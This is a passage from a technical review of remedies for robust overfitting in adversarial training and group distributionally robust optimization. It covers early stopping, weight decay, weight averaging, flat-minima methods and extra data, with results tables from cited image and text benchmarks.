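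In principle, this keeps the loss from approaching zero when the network fits its training data, as long as some possible input still has a high loss. Bennouna and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the holistic loss is at least as large as the test loss for all parameter settings at once. But searching over all possible inputs is impractical, so their algorithm instead uses the perturbed training image with the highest loss in each batch. This means it only reweights perturbed training images, so its loss can again approach zero.

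The algorithm still reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. With standard adversarial training, the robust test error of a ResNet-18 rose from 46.8% at its best to 53.9% after 200 epochs. With the holistic loss, it rose from 47.8% to 49.6%. Early stopping gave a lower error than either final network. The holistic method's test loss fell throughout training, while the standard method's rose sharply because its wrong predictions became more confident. Distributional generalization would not fully capture that change, because it covers only bounded properties and this loss has no upper limit.

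Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, allow for sampling error in another way. In addition to the attack, their adversary may move the training data by a limited average distance, so it can move some examples far and others hardly at all. It may also change labels, which counts toward that limit. They argue that training with a larger attack budget would not help, because it would not account for label errors and the budget would have to be impractically large to cover sampling error.

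Bennouna and colleagues doubt that methods that replace the usual attack budget with a limit on average movement can prevent robust overfitting. This does not conflict with the work of Selvi and colleagues, who use both limits together, and only for logistic regression.

Neither method uses predefined groups. A version for group DRO would need to account for the larger sampling error in smaller groups, because an average over 56 images is much less reliable than one over thousands.

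## Do early stopping and weight decay work in both settings?

Early stopping works in both settings if training uses the worst-case objective. Weight decay is less reliable. For group DRO on images, strong weight decay works nearly as well as early stopping, but it does not help group DRO on text, and it cannot replace early stopping in adversarial training. Early stopping also needs different held-out data in the two settings, because choosing when to stop group DRO usually requires group labels.

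### Remedies for robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues compared several remedies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. For early stopping, they used 1,000 held-out images to choose the checkpoint, and for the other remedies they trained for the full 200 epochs. An L1 penalty uses the parameters' absolute values where weight decay uses their squares, which pushes many parameters to zero. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. The table gives the test error in per cent for the best setting of each remedy.

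| Remedy | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, final | Ordinary error, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 (chosen checkpoint) | 18.2 |
| L1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| Weight decay | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

Weight decay's final error is at least 4.5 points higher than early stopping's, but the exact figure is uncertain. The main table and the published paper by Rice and colleagues give 55.2%, while an appendix to the preprint gives 51.4%. The same appendix lists a rise of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint, which fits 55.2%. However, the text describes weight decay as the better of the two penalties, which is true only if the error was 51.4%. The main table also lists the rise as 55.2, and the paper gives the best coefficient as both 0.005 and 0.05.

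Weak penalties didn't stop robust error from rising late in training, and strong ones did so only with training and test error equally high. Cutout reduced robust overfitting but didn't prevent it at any patch size. Mixup came closer to preventing it, since robust test error fluctuated but kept falling until the end of training, but it also gave the highest ordinary error.

Adding these remedies to early stopping helped little. The best checkpoints with weight decay, cutout and mixup were all within half a point of the best checkpoint without them. Early stopping alone was also enough for standard adversarial training to match TRADES, a newer algorithm that depended on early stopping too. With the same architecture and attack, standard adversarial training had a robust error of 42.3% at its best checkpoint, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES.

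### Stopping cannot replace the group objective

In their main experiments on group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues trained for a fixed one epoch on images and three on text, rather than using held-out data to decide when to stop. For strong weight decay, they raised the coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and remedy | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
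|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, weight decay | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Early stopping and weight decay raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 46 to 47 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, compared with training to convergence.

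Early-stopped ERM has almost no generalization gap on Waterbirds. Its worst-group test accuracy is only 6.7% because its training accuracy on that group is only 7.1%. After one epoch, the network has mainly learned what helps with most images. Early stopping can keep the gap small, but the training objective determines how well the network does on the rare group.

The 6.7% understates how well ERM can do, because one epoch is a bad time to stop it. Sagawa and colleagues also searched for the penalty and stopping epoch that gave the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The search included reweighting, which they implemented by sampling all groups equally often. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

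| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Stopping ERM at the best time gains at most seven points over training to convergence. Reweighting is nearly as good as group DRO on Waterbirds but worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasized the rare group. Group DRO can avoid this by reducing a group's weight once the network does well on it.

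Adversarial training probably works the same way, since stopping an ordinary network early does not usually make it robust. The comparison by Rice and colleagues doesn't test this, because all its networks were trained on attacked images. Kernel regression may be an exception, given Hou and colleagues' theorem on stopping at the right time.

### Why weight decay does more for group DRO

Training accuracy explains much of the difference. On CelebA, group DRO without a strong penalty had a worst-group error of 0% in training and 58.9% in testing. With the penalty, the error was 6.6% in training and 13.3% in testing. The penalty lowered worst-group training accuracy by 6.6 points and narrowed the gap between training and test error by 52 points.

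In adversarial training, closing the gap between training and test error means giving up far more training accuracy. The penalties that made the two errors match gave a higher final test error than the best penalty, and more than half of the test images were still misclassified under attack. Since training error was the same, these networks must also have misclassified more than half of their training images. An early-stopped network doesn't fit all its training data either, but it gives up much less training accuracy.

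One possible reason is that fitting images under attack takes a more complicated function than fitting the original images, and a strong penalty rules out such functions. Another is that the group DRO networks were pretrained, so they started with useful features, while the adversarially trained networks started from random parameters and had to learn everything under the penalty. Testing strong weight decay in adversarial training with a pretrained network, and in group DRO without pretraining, would help separate these explanations.

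The penalties are also hard to compare. Ignoring momentum, weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step by a fraction equal to the coefficient times the learning rate. This is 0.001% for the "strong" penalty on Waterbirds (a coefficient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001), and 0.005% for the default penalty in adversarial training (a coefficient of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1). A coefficient that is large in one experiment may therefore have less effect per step than the default in another. Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate when they raised the penalty, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, to keep training stable. Some of the benefit they attribute to the penalty could come from slower training.

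Weight decay can fail for groups as well as for attacks. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven coefficients between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy was never clearly better than with no penalty. Yet early stopping improved group DRO by 11 points on the same data, so there was overfitting to prevent. Whether weight decay works may depend as much on the model, the optimizer or the type of data as on the worst-case objective.

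On Waterbirds, the penalty did not prevent the network from fitting the rare group, waterbirds on land. This group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, and the worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%. If this was the worst group in testing, as seems likely, the network classified all 56 of its training images correctly. The penalty may have helped by keeping the loss on these images from getting close to zero. In the kernel theory, this is what allows group weights to affect the solution.

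### Weight decay still matters in adversarial training

Rice and colleagues found that extra weight decay cannot replace early stopping. Their default coefficient, 0.0005, was the lowest they tested, so their runs don't show whether weight decay helps at that level. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested lower values in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and keeping each run's most robust checkpoint. Robust accuracy rose from 49.5% with a coefficient of 0.0001 to 52.1% with 0.0002 and 56.6% with 0.0005, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 86%.

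With less weight decay, the networks learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. A weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, so a late cut does not fully explain why less weight decay did worse. Weight decay and early stopping therefore do partly different things, and adversarial training benefits from using both.

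Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, searched a finer range of coefficients. Low values led to robust overfitting and high ones kept the network from fitting its data. Even the best value, 0.00089, left some robust overfitting. They propose changing the coefficient at every step $t$:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\lVert \nabla w_t \rVert}{\lVert w_t \rVert}$$

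Here $w_t$ are the parameters, $\nabla w_t$ is the gradient of the classification loss and $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ is a constant. This keeps the size of the penalty's gradient in fixed proportion to that of the classification loss, so neither can dominate for long.

With early stopping in both cases, adaptive decay raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, from 45.2% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.5% to 27.2% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 baseline seems weak, because a much smaller ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with a fixed decay coefficient reached 48.5% on the same test. They cut the learning rate suddenly near the end of training instead of lowering it gradually, so part of the apparent benefit of adaptive decay may come from compensating for the gradual schedule.

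Adaptive decay seems to do more than prevent a close fit. Ghiasi and colleagues report the total training loss, including the fixed penalty, and the size of the parameters, so one can subtract the penalty to get the classification loss. On CIFAR-100, that loss is about 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.5 with adaptive decay, so the adaptive network fitted the data far less closely. But on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the loss is 2.9 with fixed decay and 2.6 with adaptive decay. The adaptive network fitted that dataset slightly more closely and was still 3 points more robust.

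### Asking for lower loss on small groups

A single penalty affects all groups, but small groups overfit more. In the Waterbirds run with strong weight decay, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's training loss that estimates its gap:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

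$\hat{L}_g$ is the group's average training loss, $n_g$ is its size and $C$ is a constant chosen on held-out data. The square root comes from classical generalization bounds, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples.

With $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With this term included, the two groups have equal loss only when the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. Group DRO therefore keeps giving extra weight to the small group after its training loss has fallen below that of the others.

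The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large, and performance on the larger groups got worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The smallest CelebA group is 25 times as large as the smallest in Waterbirds, so the same $C$ makes much less difference, and weight decay had already made the gaps more equal.

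The adjustment for group size must be combined with another remedy, because group weights lose their effect once the network fits all its training data. Adversarial training has no direct counterpart to this adjustment, because it averages over images instead of comparing groups of different sizes.

### What the held-out data must contain

Early stopping in adversarial training needs only ordinary labelled images and the computing time to attack them after each epoch. If the true robust error is 47%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is small compared with a late rise of 6 to 8 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same images also removes some of the noise. Ghiasi and colleagues held out more images, 10% of the training set, but saved time by using a three-step attack.

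For group DRO, the held-out images also need group labels, and what matters is the size of the smallest group. If a group's true accuracy is $p$ and the held-out data include $n$ of its members, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, and about 140 of them show waterbirds on land because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class. At an accuracy of 86%, the standard error for this group is 3 points. If the validation set were as skewed as the training set, it would have about 14 such images and a standard error of 9 points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds because they made the images themselves. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be noisier, and for the same reason they moved many MultiNLI examples from the training set to the validation and test sets. Published results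 with early stopping may therefore be better than a user with a single skewed dataset could achieve.

Taking the minimum over groups adds to the problem because, with many small groups, chance can determine which one looks worst at a given checkpoint. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging several of the worst groups instead. When group diversity was high, choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group. In one such case, even choosing by overall accuracy did slightly better.

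Group labels do not have to be perfect, at least in training. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. With strong weight decay, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with those four groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Stopping without group labels

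Many later methods train without group labels but still use them to choose a model, as *ProME* (2026) does. Choosing by average accuracy instead can fail badly. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) tests stopping rules on BiasedSST, a set of film reviews with an artificial misleading cue. The checkpoint with the best average accuracy had zero accuracy on the worst group.

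A better rule uses the adversary from training, a second model that gives more weight to difficult examples, and picks the checkpoint that does best under the adversary's least favourable weighting. According to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which describes the same experiment, this recovers about 60% of the performance possible with group labels, which is much better than zero but still a large loss.

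A simpler rule, stopping when accuracy on the network's worst class is highest, did better in a much broader comparison. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. On six of these datasets, they compared stopping rules that need no group labels with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. With the worst-class rule, worst-group accuracy was an average of 1.8 points below the oracle's. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left it 15.0 points below on average and 30.9 points below on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

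Worst-class accuracy works when a rare group noticeably lowers the accuracy of its class. It can fail when the group is a small part of the class, as blond men are among blond people in CelebA. On that dataset, using it lowered performance by 5.0 points on average, the largest drop on any of the six datasets, with a standard deviation of 6.3 across models.

### Shifts that early stopping does not cover

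Group-robust methods do not always help, even with a good stopping rule. Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy and found consistent gains over ERM on datasets with misleading attributes or unequal classes. Gains were small where some attributes were merely rare, and results tended to be worse than ERM where the test data contained groups absent from training. On MultiNLI, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 66.4% for ERM, but it was at a disadvantage because without group labels it could balance only the classes.

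Group labels do not solve the problem if the make-up of a group changes between validation and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chose every model by worst-group validation accuracy, then changed the make-up of the smallest group in the test data. On Waterbirds, this meant a different mix of bird species. Worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most existing methods, and by about 35% for one that had been slightly ahead on one dataset's original test data. The validation set contained the same groups but not the new mix of species, so it could not show which checkpoint would cope with the change.

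Adversarial training has a similar problem when the held-out attack is too weak. Pang and colleagues tested a different kind of early stopping, which ends the search for each training perturbation early. It raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 3 to 4 points and lowered accuracy under a ten-step attack by less than one point, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 2 to 2.5 points. Using the weaker ten-step attack to choose a checkpoint or training method would hide much of that loss.

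## Do weight averaging and extra data work in both settings?

Weight averaging and extra data can both nearly eliminate robust overfitting, but there is little evidence that either prevents group-robust collapse. No published study seems to have averaged the checkpoints of a group DRO run and measured worst-group accuracy. In a simple model, averaging helps only if it gives enough weight to parameters from before the network fits its data. Adversarial training benefits from additional ordinary images, while group-robust training probably needs more images of the rare group.

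### Uniform and exponential averages

A uniform average gives the same weight to each of $K$ saved checkpoints $\theta_k$:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

An exponential average $\theta'$ changes a little after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the current parameter vector and $\tau$ is slightly below 1. Training usually continues from the unaveraged parameters, and only testing uses the average. An early method, *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020), instead frequently loaded the average back into the network.

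Papers use the name stochastic weight averaging (SWA) for both exponential and uniform averages, but the two behave differently in long runs. In an exponential average, the weight of old parameters shrinks by a factor of $\tau$ at every step. With $\tau = 0.999$, the last 1,000 steps carry 63% of the weight, and everything more than 5,000 steps old carries less than 1%. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives $\tau = 0.995$ as a common choice, with which the last 200 steps carry about 63%. A uniform average of 100 checkpoints gives each one a weight of 1%, regardless of age.

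### What averaging can do in a linear model

In linear regression trained with very small steps, the error splits into independent components. A component with decay rate $\lambda$ has shrunk to $e^{-\lambda t}$ of its original size by time $t$. If we average the parameters over the whole run, from 0 to $T$, the share that remains is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

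At $\lambda T = 10$, the final parameters keep less than 0.01% of the component, but the average keeps 10%. Ridge regression with a penalty of $1/T$ keeps $1/(1+\lambda T)$, or about 9%. The table gives the remaining share for runs of different lengths.

| $\lambda T$ | Last parameters | Average, whole run | Average, second half | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
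| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Averaging parameters over the whole run acts like a weak penalty that weakens further as the run gets longer. Averaging only late parameters, which have already converged, gives the same interpolating solution as no averaging. An exponential average also reaches that solution if training continues long enough, because its early terms fade.

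A whole-run average can also preserve the effect of example weights. In the earlier problem with two training examples, gradient descent ended at $(0,1,-1)$ whether the weights were equal or 0.9 and 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, both runs are very close to that solution after 100 steps. But the average over those steps, including the starting point, is $(0, 0.96, -0.96)$ with equal weights and $(0.06, 0.92, -0.86)$ with unequal ones. The second average predicts 0.98 for the heavily weighted example, whose label is 1, and −0.80 for the other, whose label is −1. With fixed weights and a long run, the average's error on each example is inversely proportional to the run's length and to that example's weight.

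This suggests that averaging weights over a whole group DRO run could keep part of its advantage, but averaging only the converged part could not. This prediction is inferred from linear regression, and no theorem or experiment seems to establish it for group DRO.

It is also weaker for classifiers. When a linear classifier can fit its data, its parameters eventually grow roughly like $\ln t$ in the max-margin direction, plus a remainder that settles down. Since

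$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \ln t\,dt = \ln T - 1 = \ln\frac{T}{e}$$

the whole-run average points in about the same direction as the parameters did 37% of the way through training. In Idrissi and colleagues' 360-epoch runs on Waterbirds, that would be around epoch 132, while the best group DRO models came from epoch 6 on average. A useful average would have to end early too, and would then be a form of early stopping.

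Some evidence suggests that late group DRO steps change a network very little. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied group DRO to classifiers that had already been through ordinary training. The classifiers' losses were often so low at the start that group DRO hardly changed the parameters. Averaging the weights of nearly identical networks gives nearly the same network.

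### Averaging in adversarial training

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so averaging very different checkpoints can produce a bad network. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that an averaged network's accuracy dropped briefly after a learning-rate cut, and attributes this to the large change in parameters. Between similar checkpoints, the output is closer to linear, so averaging the parameters has about the same effect as averaging the predictions.

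Averaging checkpoints can help even if no single checkpoint is better than the others. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from the same run, all with about the same robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines SWA with distillation, in which the network also learns from the predictions of already trained networks. It reports gains of 0.2 to 2.0 points in robust accuracy and 3.7 to 6.7 points in ordinary accuracy across five datasets. Wang and colleagues later tested this combination and other remedies on CIFAR-10. The table shows each method's robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, at the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and after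 200 epochs. CutMix replaces a patch of each training image with a patch from another.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | Wide ResNet, best | Wide ResNet, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.5 | 42.3 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Exponential average | 49.9 | 43.8 | 52.7 | 46.3 |
| Exponential average and CutMix | 49.7 | 49.6 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| SWA and distillation | 49.8 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
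| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1 | 49.9 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| ReBAT | 51.1 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 54.8 |

Exponential weight averaging alone improves the best checkpoint but doesn't prevent robust overfitting. On ResNet-18, the model loses 6.1 points by the end of training with averaging, slightly more than the 5.2 points it loses without. This agrees with the linear model, because overfitted parameters gradually replace the good ones in the average.

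SWA does much better in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), which tests it without mentioning distillation. The next table shows the results, again under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | Wide ResNet, best | Wide ResNet, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0 | 42.5 | 51.8 | 46.8 |
| SWA | 48.9 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
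| Reweighted trajectory | 48.9 | 49.0 | 52.2 | 53.9 |

The baselines in the two tables are almost the same, so the difference probably comes from the type of average. SWA started after the first learning-rate cut and, in its original form, weights all later checkpoints equally. Most of those checkpoints must already have been overfitted, but their average was nearly as robust as the best of them. This can happen in the linear model, where at $\lambda T = 10$, 77% of the parameter vectors in a run fit the training data more closely than their average does. Measuring the averaged network's robust accuracy on training images would show whether it also fits the training data less closely than most of its checkpoints do.

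Dong and colleagues point out that the benefit of weight averaging depends on when averaging starts and how quickly old parameters lose weight. Their results with softer labels show that distillation can also work without averaging. But distillation can make robust overfitting worse if the teacher is poorly chosen. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that overconfident teachers contribute to robust overfitting and that reweighting the training examples reduces it.

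Averaging works poorly when it starts too late, as on SVHN, where SWA reached only 40.2% robust accuracy, compared with 45.7% for early stopping. In Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, robust test error began to rise before the first learning-rate cut, so an average that starts after the cut would contain mostly overfitted checkpoints. Averaging could have the same problem with group DRO on Waterbirds, where the best checkpoints come very early.

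### Choosing the average with held-out images

The reweighted trajectory method uses held-out data to decide how much of its recent training to keep. It saves the change in parameters $\Delta w_i$ over each block of 400 training steps. After four blocks, it replaces the current parameters with

$$\tilde w = w + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\,\Delta w_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

where $w$ is the parameter vector before the four blocks. It chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to minimize the loss on 1,000 held-out images under attack. If every coefficient is 1, training continues as usual, and if every coefficient is 0, it returns to $w$. The version in the table chooses separate coefficients for different groups of layers.

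On ResNet-18, the coefficients became very small after about epoch 150, which nearly stopped training. The method therefore works partly as automatic early stopping, though its final robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than that of early stopping.

The gain depends on choosing the coefficients with held-out images. When *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* chose them with training images instead, robust accuracy was 41.0%, below even the final result of standard adversarial training. Training the network's parameters directly on the held-out images gave 45.3%, so having 1,000 more images to learn from does not explain the gain.

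A version for group DRO could choose the coefficients by worst-group loss on held-out data. It would need group labels for those images, as early stopping usually does.

### Why averaging works better with augmentation

In Rice and colleagues' experiments, augmentation with cutout or mixup did not improve much on early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation becomes useful when combined with an exponential moving average of the weights. They trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES and used early stopping throughout. With only the standard random crops, averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.7% to 54.4%. With both CutMix and averaging, robust accuracy reached 57.5%, while a single CutMix network without averaging seems to have reached only about 52.5%.

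They argue that averaging needs checkpoints that are equally good but make different errors. CutMix keeps robust accuracy nearly flat after the learning-rate cut, so a longer average adds different checkpoints without adding worse ones. In their tests, more averaging always helped with CutMix, but with random crops alone the best decay rate $\tau$ was 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 steps, or 1.4 epochs.

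One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Without augmentation, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 49.7%, a larger gain than with CutMix, even though robust overfitting should be worst in that case. Averaging may therefore also reduce overfitting directly, as in the linear model.

ReBAT, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the averaged network to influence training. Its loss is

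$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,f_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on a perturbed image $x$. The second penalizes differences between the predictions of the current network and the averaged one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. ReBAT also cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor, which reduces robust overfitting even without averaging, so its results don't show the effect of averaging alone.

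With CutMix, training for 500 epochs instead of 200 raised ReBAT's final robust accuracy on ResNet-18 from 50.2% to 51.3%, but raised that of the ordinary exponential average only from 49.6% to 49.7%. Longer training can thus improve robustness if the method keeps individual checkpoints from getting worse.

ReBAT also worked on CIFAR-100, where its robust accuracy fell only from 27.6% to 27.3%, while the exponential average's fell from 25.8% to 20.5%.

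### Flat minima

Many of these papers explain the benefit of averaging by flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Adversarial weight perturbation aims for flatness directly by training on the worst small change $v$ to the parameters as well as the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

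With the method from *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely fell late in training. The paper cites *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) as evidence that flatter minima lead to greater robustness. But a network that fits its training images less closely may also be in a flatter region, so flatness could be a by-product of the looser fit.

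Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, add a similar step to group DRO:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \hat L_g(\theta+\varepsilon^*)$$

The perturbation $\varepsilon^*$ has a fixed size and points in the direction that most quickly raises the average loss over all training examples. The full method, ASGDRO, also rescales the perturbation to account for differences in parameter size, and then compares the groups' losses.

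Kim and colleagues argue that group DRO can stop after learning one reliable feature. A network that recognizes ducks by their webbed feet may have a low loss in every training group but fail on a duck whose feet are underwater. They illustrate this with two simulated groups and two parameters that each stand for a reliable feature. Group DRO reaches the same minimum loss whether the second group's loss is sharp or flat in one direction. ASGDRO favors the flat case, which they interpret as a network that has learned both features well. They report that ASGDRO does better than other methods under several kinds of distribution shift.

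Judging from its formula, this method might resist the collapse for another reason. When a network fits every example, all the group losses at $\theta$ are near zero, so group DRO has almost no differences in loss to act on. The losses at $\theta+\varepsilon^*$ can still differ, because a perturbation of fixed size may raise one group's loss more than another's. A fixed attack budget keeps the adversarial objective active in a similar way. Testing whether this prevents the collapse would require training ASGDRO and group DRO until both fit all their data, then comparing their worst-group accuracy without early stopping.

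### Averaging and group performance

The closest direct test of weight averaging on groups uses medical images. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 algorithms on ten datasets, including chest X-rays and brain scans, and trained more than 7,000 models. The algorithms included group DRO, sharpness-aware minimization and SWAD, a form of weight averaging that samples parameters densely during training. One measure was performance on the worst-performing group, with groups based on age, sex, race or skin type. No method did significantly better than ERM, either on data from the same source as the training set or on data from a different one.

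This is evidence against a large general benefit from averaging, but we can infer little from it about the collapse. Group DRO had no significant advantage over ERM, so there was none for averaging to preserve. Zong and colleagues tested SWAD and group DRO only as separate methods. They also used held-out data to choose models and stopping points, which could hide a late decline. Several of their datasets contain only a few hundred images or scans, so even a real improvement might not have been statistically significant.

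Model soups, which average the parameters of several separately fine-tuned networks, seem to have had no comparable test on group-robust collapse. A simple experiment would be to save checkpoints from one group DRO run, average them over different periods, and compare each average with its last checkpoint. The linear model predicts that only averages with enough weight on early checkpoints will do better. Averaging the checkpoints' predictions as well would show whether any failure came from combining incompatible parameters.

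### Extra images for adversarial training

If a network overfits because it has too few examples, more data should narrow the gap between training and test performance and prevent the late decline. Rice and colleagues tested this with 500,000 additional images, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary classifier labelled these images, and adversarial training used the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.

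With the extra images, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without them. But robust error fluctuated, averaging 47.1% over the last five epochs with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so early stopping was still necessary to get the benefit.

Rebuffi and colleagues used a similar set of 500,000 pseudo-labelled images with a larger network and saw no robust overfitting. An exponential average of the weights improved robust accuracy further, so averaging can help even when robust accuracy doesn't decline late in training.

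These results support the statistical explanation but don't rule out others. A network with eleven times as many images to fit may fit each one less closely, which could reduce robust overfitting for the same reason weight decay does. A more careful test would compare datasets of different sizes at the same robust training error.

The extra images helped even though some of their pseudo-labels were wrong. Peng and Yang's theorem implies that extra data with noisy labels can make a model less robust if it fits every training label exactly, so either the wrong labels did little harm here or the network did not fit them all.

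Generated images could help show whether the late decline comes from a lack of information or from repeated training on the same images. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can produce any number of new images, but its information about the classes comes only from that dataset and the assumptions in its design. If these images prevented the decline, repetition would be a large part of the problem. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* lists synthetic data among the remedies already in use for robust training.

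Even slight changes to existing images can improve robust accuracy. The standard random crop adds a four-pixel border to each CIFAR-10 image and cuts out a region of the original size from one of 81 positions. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments without weight averaging, this cropping raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 53.7%.

More data also increases the compute needed for training, since every additional image needs its own attack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) describes this as too compute-intensive for larger datasets. A larger network also needs more compute. With CutMix and averaging, going from 36 million to 267 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 57.5% to 60.1%, a slightly smaller gain than CutMix gave at a fixed network size.

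### Which extra data would help the rare group?

In group-robust training, the proportions of the groups matter more than the total number of examples. In Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' simulation, a classifier using the core features had to memorize about 480 of the 3,000 examples, while one using the spurious features had to memorize only the 300 minority examples. Doubling the dataset in the same proportions would raise these numbers to about 960 and 600, so the classifier using the spurious features would still have fewer examples to memorize.

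Adding only minority examples could reverse the model's preference for the spurious classifier. With 900 minority and 2,700 majority examples, the core classifier would have to memorize about 576 examples and the spurious one 900. The two would have to memorize the same number at a little over 500 minority examples. This calculation extends their memorization account to a case they did not test, and it applies only while the model can fit all the data. If the dataset grew too large for that, group weights could matter again.

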